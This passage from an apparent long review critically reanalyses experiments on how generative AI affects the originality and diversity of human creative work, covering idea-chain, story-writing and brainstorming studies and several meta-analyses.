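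The changes are small in absolute terms. The researchers' model of diversity along the chain implies a typical median distance of about 82 points in the control condition, so a rise of 1.21 points is an increase of roughly 1.5%, which someone reading two lists of tire ideas probably wouldn't notice.

The paper's text and tables give different results for low exposure. In the text, Ashkinaze and colleagues write that the *unlabeled* low-exposure condition was more diverse than the control, with a delta of 0.11. Their tables for the median, the mean and the distance to the centroid instead show this gain for the *labeled* condition, and show the unlabeled one as less diverse than the control. Since all three tables show the same pattern, the error is probably in the text.

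The two low-exposure conditions had the same number of AI examples and differed only in the labels. Their median distances were 1.08 points apart, nearly as much as the largest effect of AI exposure, a 1.21-point rise. If labels don't affect diversity, then chance can produce a 1.08-point difference in this experiment and could also have produced much of the 1.21-point rise. If labels do affect diversity, it is hard to see why two labeled AI ideas would raise it and two unlabeled ones would lower it.

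### Why the p-values are too small

The reported p-value for the rise in diversity is 0.001 in both high-exposure conditions, but that value depends on how the researchers counted their observations.

The researchers excluded the first six ideas in each chain, which left about 98 ideas for each object and condition. They drew 50 of these at random, calculated their diversity, and repeated this 50 times. With five objects, this gave 250 diversity values per condition. To compare two conditions, they paired the values and randomly swapped the condition labels within pairs 10,000 times to see how often chance produced a difference as large as the real one.

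Any two draws from the same 98 ideas have about 26 ideas in common on average, so the 250 values are not independent. The low p-value therefore does not mean that the difference would reappear with new participants and new chains.

The p-value of 0.001 is also the lowest that the procedure can produce. With 10,000 random shuffles and the researchers' adjustment, the smallest possible p-value before correction is 1 in 10,001. Because there were ten pairs of conditions to compare, the correction for multiple comparisons multiplies that smallest value by ten, to about 0.001. Five of the other eight median comparisons also have a p-value of 0.001, including the one between the labeled low-exposure condition and the control condition.

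By this test, every pair of conditions differed significantly on all three measures of diversity (thirty comparisons in total), even pairs that differed only in their labels. The researchers report no main effect of labeling, so the test is probably too sensitive.

Reshuffling whole chains would solve the main problem, and 35 chains per condition, seven for each object, are enough for that test. The test would still leave some uncertainty about whether the results apply to other objects. If each object counted as one observation, there would be only five pairs of values, and the two-sided p-value couldn't be lower than 0.0625 even if diversity rose for all five objects. The published p-values can't establish that diversity rose, but a different analysis of the same data might.

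### A decline that stopped

Ashkinaze and colleagues also report that high exposure increased how fast diversity changed along the chain. For each object and condition, they calculated the median distance between the seven ideas at the same position in the seven chains, such as the seven ideas by people who were eighth in line. They then fitted a straight line to see how this distance changed from the seventh position onward.

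| Condition | Change per step | Gap from control at position 7 | Gap from control at position 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | −0.39 | 0 | 0 |
| Low exposure, unlabeled | −0.25 | −0.6 | +1.2 |
| Low exposure, labeled | −0.02 | −1.5 | +3.3 |
| High exposure, unlabeled | +0.13 | −1.9 | +4.9 |
| High exposure, labeled | +0.18 | −2.0 | +5.3 |

The difference in slopes comes mostly from the control condition, which lost about 5 points of diversity between positions 7 and 20. The high-exposure conditions gained about 2 points, and their slopes are too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Diversity declined without AI ideas and held roughly steady with many of them, which is a more accurate description than saying that AI ideas made it grow.

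In the fitted lines, the high-exposure conditions started about 2 points less diverse than the control condition at position 7 and overtook it only at about position 11. The early gap is well within the margin of error, so it may be due to chance. But if the researchers had stopped each chain after ten people, they would probably not have found a gain in diversity and might have found a loss.

The slopes are weak evidence. The p-values for the two high-exposure conditions, 0.03 and 0.02, appear to be uncorrected, and neither would be below 0.05 after a correction for the four comparisons with the control condition. After accounting for the object, the model also treats neighboring positions in a chain as independent, although the eighth person in each chain had just read the seventh person's idea. A chain that stays on an unusual theme for several steps can raise diversity at all of those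 positions.

The researchers argue that small differences in rates of change can add up to large differences over time. This is true if the rates stay the same, but a chain of 20 people is too short to show whether they do. There are practical limits on the cosine distance between ideas for the same object and on how often people can repeat the same obvious ideas, so extending the trend lines to a hundred people would be guesswork.

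### Did AI ideas interrupt convergence?

The researchers suggest that people in the control condition gradually converged on similar ideas because they saw only one another's, and that AI ideas partly reset this process. This is plausible, because people in brainstorming experiments tend to stay close to the ideas they have just seen. The researchers also ask whether AI could reduce groupthink.

However, the trend measures whether separate chains became more alike, not whether people who saw one another's ideas converged. The seven ideas at each position came from seven different chains, so none of their writers had seen the others' work. If everyone in one tire chain turned to footwear and everyone in another turned to musical instruments, each chain would converge, but the distance between the chains would stay large or even grow. Copying within chains therefore does not explain a decline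 in this distance.

The overall measure of diversity has the same limitation. The 98 ideas for one object and condition form 4,753 pairs, and only 637 of these (13%) are pairs from the same chain. If only the same-chain pairs had changed, their mean distance would have had to rise by about 10 points to produce the 1.34-point rise in the overall mean.

Such a large change is unlikely, because the control chains showed little sign of converging. The coefficients imply that a control participant's idea was typically about 82 points from the examples they had just read, roughly the same as the distance between ideas from separate chains. If the chains had been converging, people's ideas should have been closer to the examples they read than to ideas from other chains.

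A more direct comparison also found no difference between conditions in how far participants' ideas were from the examples they saw (F = 0.09, p = 0.98). This distance should have been smaller in the control condition if control participants had been following a shared theme while AI examples pulled others away from it. The distance also did not shrink significantly as the chains went on. But the standard errors for differences between conditions are at least 1.5 points, so these comparisons could have missed an effect as small as the rise in overall diversity.

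One result fits the researchers' explanation better. Participants' ideas were about 0.4 points farther from the examples they saw for each seed (an idea from an earlier study) among those examples. That would add up to 2.4 points for someone who saw six seeds instead of none. People may have stayed closer to fellow participants' ideas than to the seeds, or the seeds may have been different because they came from studies with other kinds of participants.

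Another possible explanation is that some participants borrowed from ChatGPT, so the pool contained ideas from two sources. Such mixing raises diversity without any interruption, as long as the borrowed ideas are a small share of the pool and far enough from the usual human ones. The low-exposure results do not fit this explanation, although the data are too noisy to rule it out. In the formula for a mixed pool, each additional share of AI influence adds less diversity than the one before, so if two AI examples had half as much influence as four, they should have produced at least half the gain. The two high-exposure conditions gained 1.12 points in mean distance on average, so the low-exposure conditions should have gained at least 0.56, but their average change was −0.06.

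The design also makes it impossible to tell whether the AI was responsible. After the first six people, control participants saw only recent ideas from their own chain, while high-exposure participants still saw four random ideas from outside it. The two groups therefore differed both in who wrote the examples and in how the researchers chose them. Random ideas written by people might have had the same effect. Testing this would require a condition where participants saw two recent ideas from their chain and four random ideas that people had written in earlier studies.

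### Labels, confidence and difficult objects

Labeling ideas as AI-written had no overall effect on originality. To see who followed the AI examples, Ashkinaze and colleagues measured how similar each participant's idea was to the closest AI example that participant had seen. They call this similarity score "AI adoption", but it can be high by coincidence. Even a person who ignores the examples is more likely to write something close to one of them after seeing four than after seeing two.

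Participants' ideas usually had low similarity to the AI ideas they saw. The researchers' coefficients imply an average similarity of roughly 0.2 to 0.3, where 1 means the same direction in embedding space, so most people did not copy. Comparing control participants' ideas with AI ideas they had never seen would show how much of this similarity is coincidence.

The effect of labels depended on how creative participants thought they were. They had estimated, on a slider from 0 to 100, what percentage of other people they were more creative than. The figures below show how much the similarity score, multiplied by 100, changed when the number of AI examples rose from two to four.

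| Self-rated creativity | AI ideas unlabeled | AI ideas labeled |
|---|---|---|
| Low | +6.0 | −1.7 |
| High | +5.8 | +7.5 |

Labels removed the effect of seeing more AI ideas for people who rated themselves low, and the difference between labeled and unlabeled ideas was significant (p = 0.03). Labels made no significant difference for people who rated themselves high (p = 0.59). Extra examples raise the similarity score by chance with or without labels, so this increase does not affect the comparison.

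The researchers describe these groups as the bottom and top 10% of participants, but the published figures match predictions for people who set the slider to 10 and 90. Three-quarters of participants rated themselves at 44 or higher, so few can have chosen a number near 10. The result for low self-ratings therefore depends heavily on assuming that the effect changes linearly with self-rating.

Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that people who feel creative judge ideas by their content and won't be "duped" into using AI ideas. The first claim is a reasonable guess, since confident people may rely less on cues about the source. The second doesn't follow from the data, because the ideas of people who feel creative still became more similar to AI ideas when they saw more of them, whether or not they knew the source.

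Beliefs about AI also mattered, but less. When the AI ideas in the high-exposure condition had no labels, people who considered AI less creative produced ideas 4.7 points closer to them than people who considered it more creative (p = 0.005). With labels, the difference was only 1.3 points and not significant. The researchers infer that labels may stop skeptics from using AI ideas they would otherwise accept. But here again the figures are for fixed points on the scale, and both points describe people who rated AI as more creative than humans, either slightly or greatly, so the result is little evidence about true skeptics.

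The researchers also examined whether people follow AI ideas more when the object is difficult. They called an object difficult if control participants' ideas for it had low originality scores. They then ranked the five objects by difficulty and by how closely participants' ideas resembled the AI ideas, and compared the two rankings. Under high exposure, the rank correlation was 0.8 with labels and 0.3 without. This could mean that people knowingly turn to AI when they are stuck, and an earlier study of writing with AI examples found a similar pattern. But with only five objects, random rankings would produce a correlation at least as strong as 0.8, positive or negative, 13% of the time. The researchers call the finding speculative.

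### Limits and follow-up studies

Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that they tested one task, one model and one prompt, and that any errors by the originality scorer affect their results. They chose a plain prompt because ordinary users would probably write one, but a prompt that asked for bolder or more varied ideas might have had a different effect. They also suggest an experiment that passes only the best AI ideas to the next person. This would be closer to how people share ideas online, where popular posts reach far more readers than random ones.

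No replication of the experiment appears to have been published as of December 2026. *Two-player Alternate Uses Test* (2026) cites it and adapts its task for two people or a person and an AI, but its participants work with a partner rather than seeing a stranger's ideas. *Epitome* (2025), which presents a platform for social science experiments with AI, includes a replication of Doshi and Hauser's story-writing study in Chinese. It found that AI help made individual work more creative and the stories 9% to 11% more similar. *Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models* (2024) likewise found that people's ideas were more similar as a group when they brainstormed with ChatGPT than when they used a creativity tool without AI.

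These studies tested AI assistance, so their results do not contradict an experiment on passive exposure. But the evidence for a rise in diversity still comes from a single experiment, which used a model from 2023. A reanalysis by chain could show whether the rise is larger than chance would produce, without new participants. Only a new experiment could test whether current models have the same effect and whether random human ideas would work as well.

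## Experiments that compare people with and without AI help

In most experiments on AI and creativity, one group does a task with a model's help and another does it without. Researchers usually find that AI improves individual pieces of work and makes them more alike. The sizes of both effects vary between experiments, partly because "without AI" can mean working alone, searching the web, drawing cards from a deck or talking to another person.

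### Stories written with ideas from GPT-4

Doshi and Hauser asked 293 people in the United Kingdom to write an eight-sentence adventure story for readers aged about 15 to 24. The story had to take place on the open seas, in a jungle or on another planet. The writers came from Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and had no special skill in writing.

The experiment randomly assigned writers to three groups. In one group, 95 people wrote without AI. In another, 100 people could press a button to get one three-sentence story idea from GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest model. In the third, 98 people could request up to five ideas. Writers in the two AI groups could not write their own prompts, reply to the model or copy and paste its text. In the one-idea group, 82 people asked for an idea. In the five-idea group, 93 did, and the group averaged 2.55 ideas per person.

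Another 600 people each read six stories, without knowing that some writers had access to AI, and rated them on nine-point scales. Doshi and Hauser's novelty index averages these readers' ratings of how novel, original and rare a story seemed. Their usefulness index covers how well a story suited its audience, whether it could be turned into a book, and whether a publisher would be likely to develop it.

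| Compared with no AI | One idea available | Up to five ideas available |
|---|---|---|
| Rated novelty | +0.21 (5.4%) | +0.31 (8.1%) |
| Rated usefulness | +0.19 (3.7%) | +0.45 (9.0%) |
| Enjoyment | +0.22 | +0.38 |
| Plot twists | +0.38 | +0.47 |
| Similarity to the other stories, from 0 to 100 | +0.87 | +0.72 |

All these differences are statistically significant, but the gains in quality are less than half a point on a nine-point scale. Readers also found the stories from the five-idea group better written and less boring, but no funnier.

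Most of the benefit went to writers who seemed less creative based on the Divergent Association Task, which everyone took before writing. Among low scorers, access to five AI ideas raised novelty by 10.7% and usefulness by 11.5%, and readers rated their stories up to 26.6% better written. High scorers' stories got good ratings with or without AI. With AI, the two groups' stories were rated about equally, and Doshi and Hauser found no sign that AI improved the best stories.

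These percentages come from a statistical model that fits a single trend across all test scores, so the figures for the lowest scorers depend partly on everyone else's results. Listing ten unrelated words is also a narrow test of storytelling ability. Low and high scorers asked the AI for ideas equally often, so heavier use does not explain why low scorers gained more.

### How much more alike the stories became

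To measure similarity, Doshi and Hauser compared each story's embedding with the average embedding of all the other stories in its group, and multiplied the cosine similarity by 100. They describe the increases as 10.7% and 8.9% of the 8.1-point range of scores in the group without AI. That range is a poor basis for comparison because it depends only on the two most extreme stories. The reported p-value for the five-idea group implies a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, which makes the increases roughly 0.5 and 0.4 standard deviations. These are moderate increases, so many AI-assisted stories must still have been less typical of their group than many unaided stories were.

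The stories were also closer to the ideas their writers had seen than unaided stories were to a random GPT-4 idea on the same topic, by 4.3 points in the one-idea group and 4.1 points in the five-idea group. This difference was about five times as large as the increase in similarity among the stories, probably because GPT-4 gave different writers somewhat different ideas, so their stories did not all change in the same way. If so, a model with more varied ideas should cause less convergence. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) explores this possibility by giving the AI different personas.

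### Is it a social dilemma?

Doshi and Hauser compare their results to a social dilemma because a writer who learns that readers prefer AI-assisted stories has a reason to use AI, while the loss of variety affects everyone who writes or reads. If publishers and self-published authors all respond to this incentive, the stories on sale become better but more like one another.

In a strict social dilemma, each writer does better with AI whatever the others do, but everyone is worse off when all use it than when nobody does. The experiment supports the first condition only for one mixture of stories, about a third of which were written by people without access to AI. Each reader saw only six stories. Someone who had read fifty similar sea adventures might find the next one less original, and the advantage of using AI would then shrink as more people used it.

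The experiment did not test the second condition, because Doshi and Hauser measured how similar the stories were but not how much readers would mind the similarity. Readers might well accept slightly less variety if the stories were slightly better.

The incentive to use AI may also be weaker outside the experiment. Writers with access to AI did not rate their own stories any higher than writers without access did, so they would have to learn about the improvement from readers. When evaluators found out that a writer had received AI ideas, they rated the writer's claim to own the story at least 25% weaker. But 88% of the writers who could get an idea from GPT-4 asked for one without any evidence that it would help. People may adopt AI just because it makes a task easier.

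### A gain and a loss in the same data

Doshi and Hauser suspected that AI would have a larger effect on creativity if writers could control the model themselves. Byung Cheol Lee of the University of Houston and Jaeyeon Chung of Rice University found larger gains in experiments with ChatGPT, published in *Nature Human Behaviour*. They write in Fast Company Middle East that they randomly assigned people to use ChatGPT, use Google or think up ideas on their own. One task was to turn an old tennis racket and a garden hose into something new, and another was to design an innovative dining table. Judges rated the ideas for creativity without knowing which help each person had received. Holzner and colleagues list the experiments as having 1,701 participants and using GPT-3.5.

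Ideas produced with ChatGPT scored 0.32 to 1.88 standard deviations higher, depending on the experiment. At the low end, the average ChatGPT-aided idea scored higher than about 63% of comparison-group ideas, and at the high end about 97%. Prochazka, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A comment on "An Empirical Investigation of the Impact of ChatGPT on Creativity"*, reran the original code on the original data and got the same results. They found two minor coding errors and a typographical error, but none affected the conclusions.

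The participants may have added little to ChatGPT's ideas. Lee and Chung found that judges rated these ideas as about equally creative whether or not people had modified them. Prochazka and colleagues found no significant correlation between how long people spent on the task with ChatGPT and how creative their ideas were (r = −0.079, p = 0.449). This result is too weak to support their conclusion that human effort adds nothing to ChatGPT's contribution. People can take a long time because they are distracted, and the p-value implies a sample of only about 94 people, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.28 to 0.13.

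If people mostly pass on a model's answers, their ideas will be about as varied as the model's own answers to separate requests. In 2025, Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch reanalyzed Lee and Chung's data and found very little variety in the ideas produced with ChatGPT. In the toy task, only 6% of these ideas were unique, compared with 100% of the unaided ideas. *New in Nature*, a summary from the researchers' own Mack Institute, reports that ChatGPT-aided ideas were significantly less diverse in 37 of 45 statistical comparisons across five experiments. These comparisons draw on the same few sets of ideas, so they are much weaker evidence than 45 separate experiments would be.

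The group that searched the web is a useful control because its members also had outside help. Axios (2025), in *Study: ChatGPT's creativity gap*, reports that this group produced the most unique concepts in the toy task but gives no percentage. This fits with the 100% for unaided ideas if Axios means the number of unique concepts rather than their share of the pool, since a larger group can produce more. Either way, outside help alone did not make the ideas less varied. People who search the web choose their own queries and pages and still have to invent the toy, while ChatGPT can generate a finished toy idea, including its name.

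The participants' prompts were partly responsible for the convergence. According to Knowledge at Wharton, many participants gave ChatGPT similar prompts, so more varied ones might have produced more varied toys. One of the five experiments showed no clear drop in diversity. The researchers suggest its task was so restrictive that people had little room to differ even without AI.

The two analyses are compatible because Lee and Chung's judges scored ideas one at a time, so the ninth toy called "Build-a-Breeze Castle" could score as high as the first. A toy company that collected the ChatGPT group's ideas would have a few good ones, repeated many times.

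Lee and Chung do not appear to have published a reply to the reanalysis, perhaps because Meincke and colleagues accept the finding that ChatGPT improved individual ideas. Axios reports that Meincke and colleagues also tried GPT-4, whose ideas were more varied than GPT-3.5's but still far less varied than people's.

### Variety within one person's list

Anderson, Shah and Kreminski (2024), in *Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation*, compared ChatGPT as a brainstorming aid with Oblique Strategies, a deck of cards with short, cryptic suggestions for getting past a creative block. Each person's list of ideas was about equally varied with either tool, so a ChatGPT user may not notice any loss of variety. But the ideas of different ChatGPT users were more alike than those of different card users.

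Anderson and colleagues expected that a model might broaden each person's range of ideas while making different people's ideas more alike. They found that ideas became more alike across people, but did not find that each person's range broadened. The comparison with the card group is informative because everyone in that group also drew on a single shared source. A card suggests a way to think about the problem, and the user still has to supply the idea. With only 36 participants, the experiment gives a rough estimate at best.

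### After the help ends

In *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs*, Kumar, Jordan and colleagues (2024) tested whether AI help affects what people do later without it. They asked 460 people to list creative uses for three objects, with two minutes for each. One group worked without AI. Another saw seven uses written by GPT-4o for each object and was free to use them. A third saw seven strategies from GPT-4o, based on SCAMPER, a brainstorming checklist that suggests changes such as substituting or combining parts. Everyone then played the video game Snake for a minute and listed uses for a new object without help.

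While the AI was available, the three groups did not differ significantly in originality (p = 0.151) or in the diversity of ideas across people. GPT-4o's ideas averaged 3.25 out of 5 for originality, nearly half a point higher than the ideas of the people who saw them. Those people submitted about five ideas per object, although they could see seven from GPT-4o. Kumar and colleagues suggest that these participants preferred to come up with their own ideas or failed to see that the AI's were better.

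Lee and Chung's participants seem to have used much of what ChatGPT gave them, and their work became both better and more alike. Kumar and colleagues' participants mostly didn't use the AI's ideas, and neither the quality nor the similarity of their work changed much. This suggests that both effects depend on how much of the model's output ends up in people's answers, but the tasks and models also differed, so the comparison does not prove it. Kumar and colleagues' results also bear on the experiment by Ashkinaze and colleagues, which used the same five objects and the same originality scorer. In Kumar and colleagues' experiment, people who saw a list made up entirely of AI ideas did not produce more diverse ideas than people who saw no ideas.

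In the final round, the ideas of people who had seen strategies were less original than those of people who had never had AI help (p = 0.009), and more alike. People who had seen finished ideas did about as well as those without AI. This suggests that the strategies did not teach people to think for themselves. Perhaps people kept applying the same few strategies to the new object, since their new ideas also tended to resemble their own earlier ones, although that difference narrowly missed significance.

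Kumar and colleagues describe the homogenization as persistent, which is not quite accurate across people. The strategy group's ideas were no more alike than the other groups' while it had help, and the difference appeared only afterward. Within individual lists, the strategy users' ideas were more alike than those of people without AI in both phases. The comparison across people used 150 random samples of seven ideas, so it has the same weakness as the repeated sampling by Ashkinaze and colleagues. The session took about 12 minutes, so the experiment also provides little evidence about the effects of using AI for months.

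A parallel experiment with 640 people used puzzles with a single correct answer, such as finding the word that goes with "shelf", "log" and "worm" (book). People who had received hints from GPT-4o were 10.6 percentage points less accurate on later, unaided puzzles than people who had received none (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 18.6). Guidance from a model therefore seems to have hurt later performance on both kinds of task, at least in the short run.

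### When the alternative is another person

Researchers at Penn State argue that people who work with a chatbot should be compared with people who work with a human partner, since both kinds of partner contribute words and ideas. McAuliffe's *Q&A* (2026), an interview with two of the researchers, describes their experiment with 68 pairs of people and 72 pairs of a person and a chatbot. Partners took turns in the Alternate Uses Task and in writing a story.

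Two people working together listed about 10 uses for each object, while a person and a chatbot listed about 12. The AI's ideas averaged about 13 words and the human ones three. The AI's apparent advantage in originality disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the length of the answers. This adjustment matters because automatic scorers tend to favor longer answers.

Pairs of people produced more varied ideas than people paired with a chatbot. Some of this gap would exist even if the chatbot had no influence on people, because the second group's ideas include the chatbot's own, which tend to be alike. The researchers therefore also compared only the ideas that people contributed, and people with a human partner still had more varied ideas. Ideas became more varied over time in both groups, but more so in the human pairs.

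This result may mean that the chatbot narrowed people's thinking, or that a human partner broadened it. Suppose the diversity of people's ideas is 0.60 when they work alone, 0.60 with a chatbot and 0.65 with another person. An experiment with a solo control group would show that the chatbot has no effect on diversity, while one with human pairs as the control would show that diversity is 0.05 lower with the chatbot. Similarly, if originality is 3.0 for people alone and 3.3 with either kind of partner, AI adds 0.3 points compared with working alone and nothing compared with working with another person.

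As McAuliffe describes it, the Penn State experiment assigned everyone to a partner, so it can't separate the two explanations. The researchers suggest that people may have been less engaged when they worked with the AI. Human pairs also require twice as many people, so for a company deciding how to use its staff, a fairer test might compare each pair with two people who brainstorm separately and pool their ideas. Earlier research found that people often do better that way than in groups.

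BGR's *Two Humans Are More Creative Than One Human With ChatGPT, Study Shows* reports a similar finding by researchers in Schaffhausen, Switzerland. Both studies show that another person, when available, may be a better partner than AI, but neither shows that a lone writer should avoid AI.

### Pooling the experiments

In the conference paper *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), Alwin de Rooij and Michael Mose Biskjaer combined 61 estimates from 19 studies that measured how alike people's work was. They found that AI use made work more similar by 0.334 standard deviations. In a typical study, this would make the average AI-assisted piece more similar to the others than about 63% of unaided pieces are. The effect held up in sensitivity analyses, and publication bias (the tendency to publish striking results and leave out null ones) did not explain it.

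*Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026), a longer version of the analysis, found stronger homogenization when people looked for ideas within a defined topic than when they did open-ended exercises. *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026) gives improving public transportation as an example of the first kind of task and finding uses for a paper clip as an example of the second. Homogenization in the other two categories, writing and visual art, did not clearly differ from that in the open-ended exercises.

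Dolan attributes this to people relying more on the model's predictable suggestions when a problem is specific. That would fit the small effects in experiments with the Alternate Uses Task, such as Kumar and colleagues'. But Meincke and colleagues blamed a very restrictive task for the one experiment in which ChatGPT did not clearly reduce diversity. Both could be right if homogenization is greatest on tasks specific enough for the model to repeat similar answers but broad enough for people to give different ones.

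De Rooij and Biskjaer also found signs that people's work stays more alike after they stop using AI, and they found a small effect in data from outside the laboratory. Both findings rest on few studies, and most of the evidence comes from studies of tools that produce text.

Holzner and colleagues estimated a much larger loss of diversity, but from only six estimates in four studies. They also reported a meta-analytic result on the creativity of individual work, as did *Uneven Gains of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Creativity Enhancement*.

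| Meta-analysis | Outcome | Studies | Estimates | Effect of AI help, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| de Rooij and Biskjaer | Similarity between people's work | 19 | 61 | +0.33 |
| Holzner and colleagues | Diversity | 4 | 6 | −0.86 (−1.33 to −0.40) |
| Holzner and colleagues | Individual creativity | 12 | 21 | +0.27 (0.02 to 0.53) |
| *Uneven Gains* | Individual creativity | 44 | 141 | +0.54 (0.27 to 0.81) |

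Holzner and colleagues' diversity figure is probably too large. It shrank to −0.66 when they removed one outlier. Judging by its title and the 60 models it tested, one of the four studies behind the figure also appears to compare human stories with stories written by models, not by people with AI help. Holzner and colleagues left out the experiment by Ashkinaze and colleagues, which found a rise in diversity, although they used it elsewhere to compare people to AI.

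A small change in similarity can look large when researchers express it in standard deviations, as in Terwiesch and colleagues' comparisons of AI and human ideas. The table therefore doesn't show that AI reduces diversity more than it increases creativity.

The direction of the effects is easier to compare. Holzner and colleagues estimate how much the true effect varies between experiments. If true effects follow a normal distribution, the true effect would be a loss of diversity in about 94% of similar experiments, but a gain in creativity in only about 68%. It is therefore unsurprising when an experiment finds that AI doesn't improve people's work. The 94% figure is shaky because it comes from only six estimates.

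The gains in creativity also depend heavily on Lee and Chung. Their experiments supply six of Holzner and colleagues' 21 estimates, and only one other estimate comes from laypeople. Holzner and colleagues checked their result by removing one estimate at a time, so they never removed all six together. They report that laypeople gained 0.65 standard deviations from AI help while academic and business participants gained nothing, and that GPT-3.5 helped people more than GPT-4 did. Both patterns may partly reflect the tasks Lee and Chung chose. The larger gain for laypeople has independent support, because *Uneven Gains* also found that non-experts benefited more, although it warns of possible publication bias. The apparent advantage of GPT-3.5 is harder to believe, because GPT-4 did better than other models when Holzner and colleagues compared AI working alone with people.

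## Experiments that change what the AI supplies and what people do

An AI system can give someone a finished answer, a few loose ideas, or a better wording of an idea they already had. Some experiments vary how the work is divided between the AI and the person, and others vary how different the AI's suggestions are from one another. Because the task stays the same, these experiments can help explain why diversity falls in most studies but not all.

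### Eleven ways to divide a task

The broadest of these experiments is *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, by Nguyen and colleagues. Participants wrote either a one-sentence scientific hypothesis or a story of three to five sentences. One hypothesis had to explain why a lake is warmer than another that gets the same sunlight, and one story had to contain the words "stamp", "letter" and "send". The researchers split the work into having ideas, drafting and finishing, and compared people working alone with five ways of sharing these steps:

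- The AI does everything, and the person copies its answer.
- The AI has the ideas and writes a draft, which the person finishes.
- The person has the ideas and writes a draft, which the AI finishes.
- The person has the ideas, and the AI writes the answer.
- The AI has the ideas, and the person writes the answer.

There were eleven settings in all, including two versions of each of these five. One version used a single model, Qwen3-235B. The other picked at random from five models and gave them personas, such as a fan of crime novels who lives in Washington, D.C. The researchers collected about 50 pieces for each task in each setting, or 4,400 in total. For the copying settings, they used the model's answers directly, assuming people would submit them unchanged.

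With the single model, copying raised average quality the most, saved the most time and reduced diversity the most. For example, three people who had to explain why the stars were vanishing suggested an artist erasing an illusion, a huge cloud, and aliens draining the stars' energy. Three of the model's answers involved dark matter, which two of them described as alive. When the person and the AI shared the drafting and finishing, diversity was higher than with copying but lower than when people worked alone. Having the AI finish people's drafts improved quality more than having people finish the AI's drafts, but it saved people almost no time.

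The exception came when the AI supplied ideas and people wrote the answers. Even when everyone used the AI this way, their hypotheses were more diverse than those of people working alone, and their stories were only slightly less diverse. When people supplied the ideas and the AI wrote the text, diversity was lower on both tasks.

This is surprising if variety comes mainly from ideas. But the AI's ideas were phrases of three to five words, so people still had to invent most of the hypothesis. They could also ask for new ideas at any time. The model's uniform style may explain part of the difference too.

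### When people can refuse the help

In practice, people decide whether to use AI. Nguyen and colleagues therefore ran a follow-up on the hypothesis tasks with GPT-5.4. Three groups of about 50 people could each accept or decline one kind of help. The table compares each whole group, including those who declined, with people working alone, whose scores are set to 1.

| Help on offer | Share who accepted | Diversity | Quality | Time spent |
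|---|---|---|---|---|
| A finished answer to copy | 50% | 0.84 | 1.24 | 0.60 |
| A draft to finish | 53% | 0.94 | 1.03 | 0.79 |
| Ideas to write from | 67% | 1.05 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

In the last row, diversity was 5% higher than the human-only level and quality was 5% lower. This suggests "different, not better", but neither difference is reliable. Almost every piece had only one quality rating, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the average rating was about 0.55 and the standard deviation about 0.3 (both are guesses), the margin of error for the quality difference between two sets of 200 pieces would be about 11%. The true margin is probably wider, because each person wrote four of the pieces.

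The rise in diversity also depends on the sample. In the sample used to validate the diversity measure, hypotheses that people wrote from GPT-5.4's ideas were 0.98 times as diverse as human-only hypotheses, or 1.02 times by the human annotators' counts. That sample is too small to rule out a slight rise. Together, the samples suggest that AI ideas did little to reduce the diversity of hypotheses and may have increased it slightly.

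The figures for copying can be used to estimate the between-source distance, which most studies leave out. In the validation sample, GPT-5.4's answers were 0.33 times as diverse as people's, and the researchers calculated a figure of 0.83 for a half-and-half mixture. Putting both numbers into the formula for a mixed pool gives a between-source distance of about 0.995, so a copied answer was about as far from a human answer as two human answers were from each other. On these numbers, diversity would fall by less than 1% if a tenth of people copied the model, and by two-thirds if everyone did.

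### How well the curves predicted new settings

In the main study, the researchers simulated different adoption rates, rather than observing them, by mixing AI-assisted pieces with unaided ones in different proportions. The follow-up supports this method for diversity, because mixing gave 0.83, 0.91 and 1.04 for the three kinds of help, close to the observed 0.84, 0.94 and 1.05 in the table. For quality, mixing gave 1.31, 1.11 and 1.05, all higher than the observed values. People who accept help may differ from those who decline it, and having a choice may change how people work.

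Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether their model could predict the diversity curve for an AI setting it had not been fitted to. They left out one of the ten settings, fitted the model to the other nine, predicted the missing curve, and repeated this for every setting.

| What the predictor used | Typical error, hypotheses | Typical error, stories |
|---|---|---|
| Human-only diversity and the adoption rate | 0.029 | 0.034 |
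| Also the AI's own diversity and its distance from human answers | 0.023 | 0.020 |
| Also an estimate of the AI's influence on the final text | 0.015 | 0.016 |

On this scale, two answers at the median distance count as 0.63 apart, so the best predictor was typically wrong by about 2% or 3% of human-only diversity. This is a good result, but the test was fairly easy. Every curve starts at the human-only level, which the predictor was given, so errors at low adoption rates had to be small. For each missing setting, the data also included one with the same division of work but the other version of the AI, and the best predictor used the estimate of influence from that setting. The tasks were the same too. The method could help a company forecast how changing models would affect work it has already studied, but there is no evidence yet that it works for a new kind of task.

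In the fitted model for stories, with half of people using the AI for ideas, diversity depended more on how far the AI's stories were from human ones than on how much the AI's stories varied among themselves. This follows from the mixture formula, because pairs of one human and one AI answer outnumber pairs of two AI answers when the AI's effective share of the pool is below two-thirds. A company that wants to protect diversity at moderate adoption should therefore focus most on whether its AI produces ideas that people don't.

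### Making the suggestions more varied

Using five models with personas, rather than one model without a persona, raised diversity in most settings, but the size of the increase varied widely. The figures below are changes in diversity at full adoption, as a share of human-only diversity.

| Division of work | Hypotheses | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Person copies the AI's answer | +0.44 | +0.46 |
| AI finishes the person's draft | +0.14 | +0.18 |
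| AI writes from the person's ideas | +0.13 | +0.18 |
| Person finishes the AI's draft | +0.04 | +0.14 |
| Person writes from the AI's ideas | −0.02 | +0.08 |

Varied suggestions helped most when people copied them and least when people wrote the answer themselves. In the copying settings, personas alone accounted for more than half of the gain and using several models for the rest. This split is uncertain because it relies on only about ten pieces per task, all from one of the five models. The two story figures of +0.18 also match to three decimal places, as do their breakdowns, so one of them may be a copying error in the paper.

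Wan and Kalman (2025), in *Using Generative AI Personas Increases Collective Diversity in Human Ideation*, modified Doshi and Hauser's story experiment to test varied AI suggestions. They created ten personas with different cultural backgrounds, favorite genres and styles of thinking, and had GPT-4o write 30 adventure plots as each persona. Participants then wrote stories without AI help, with one of these 300 plots, or with up to five.

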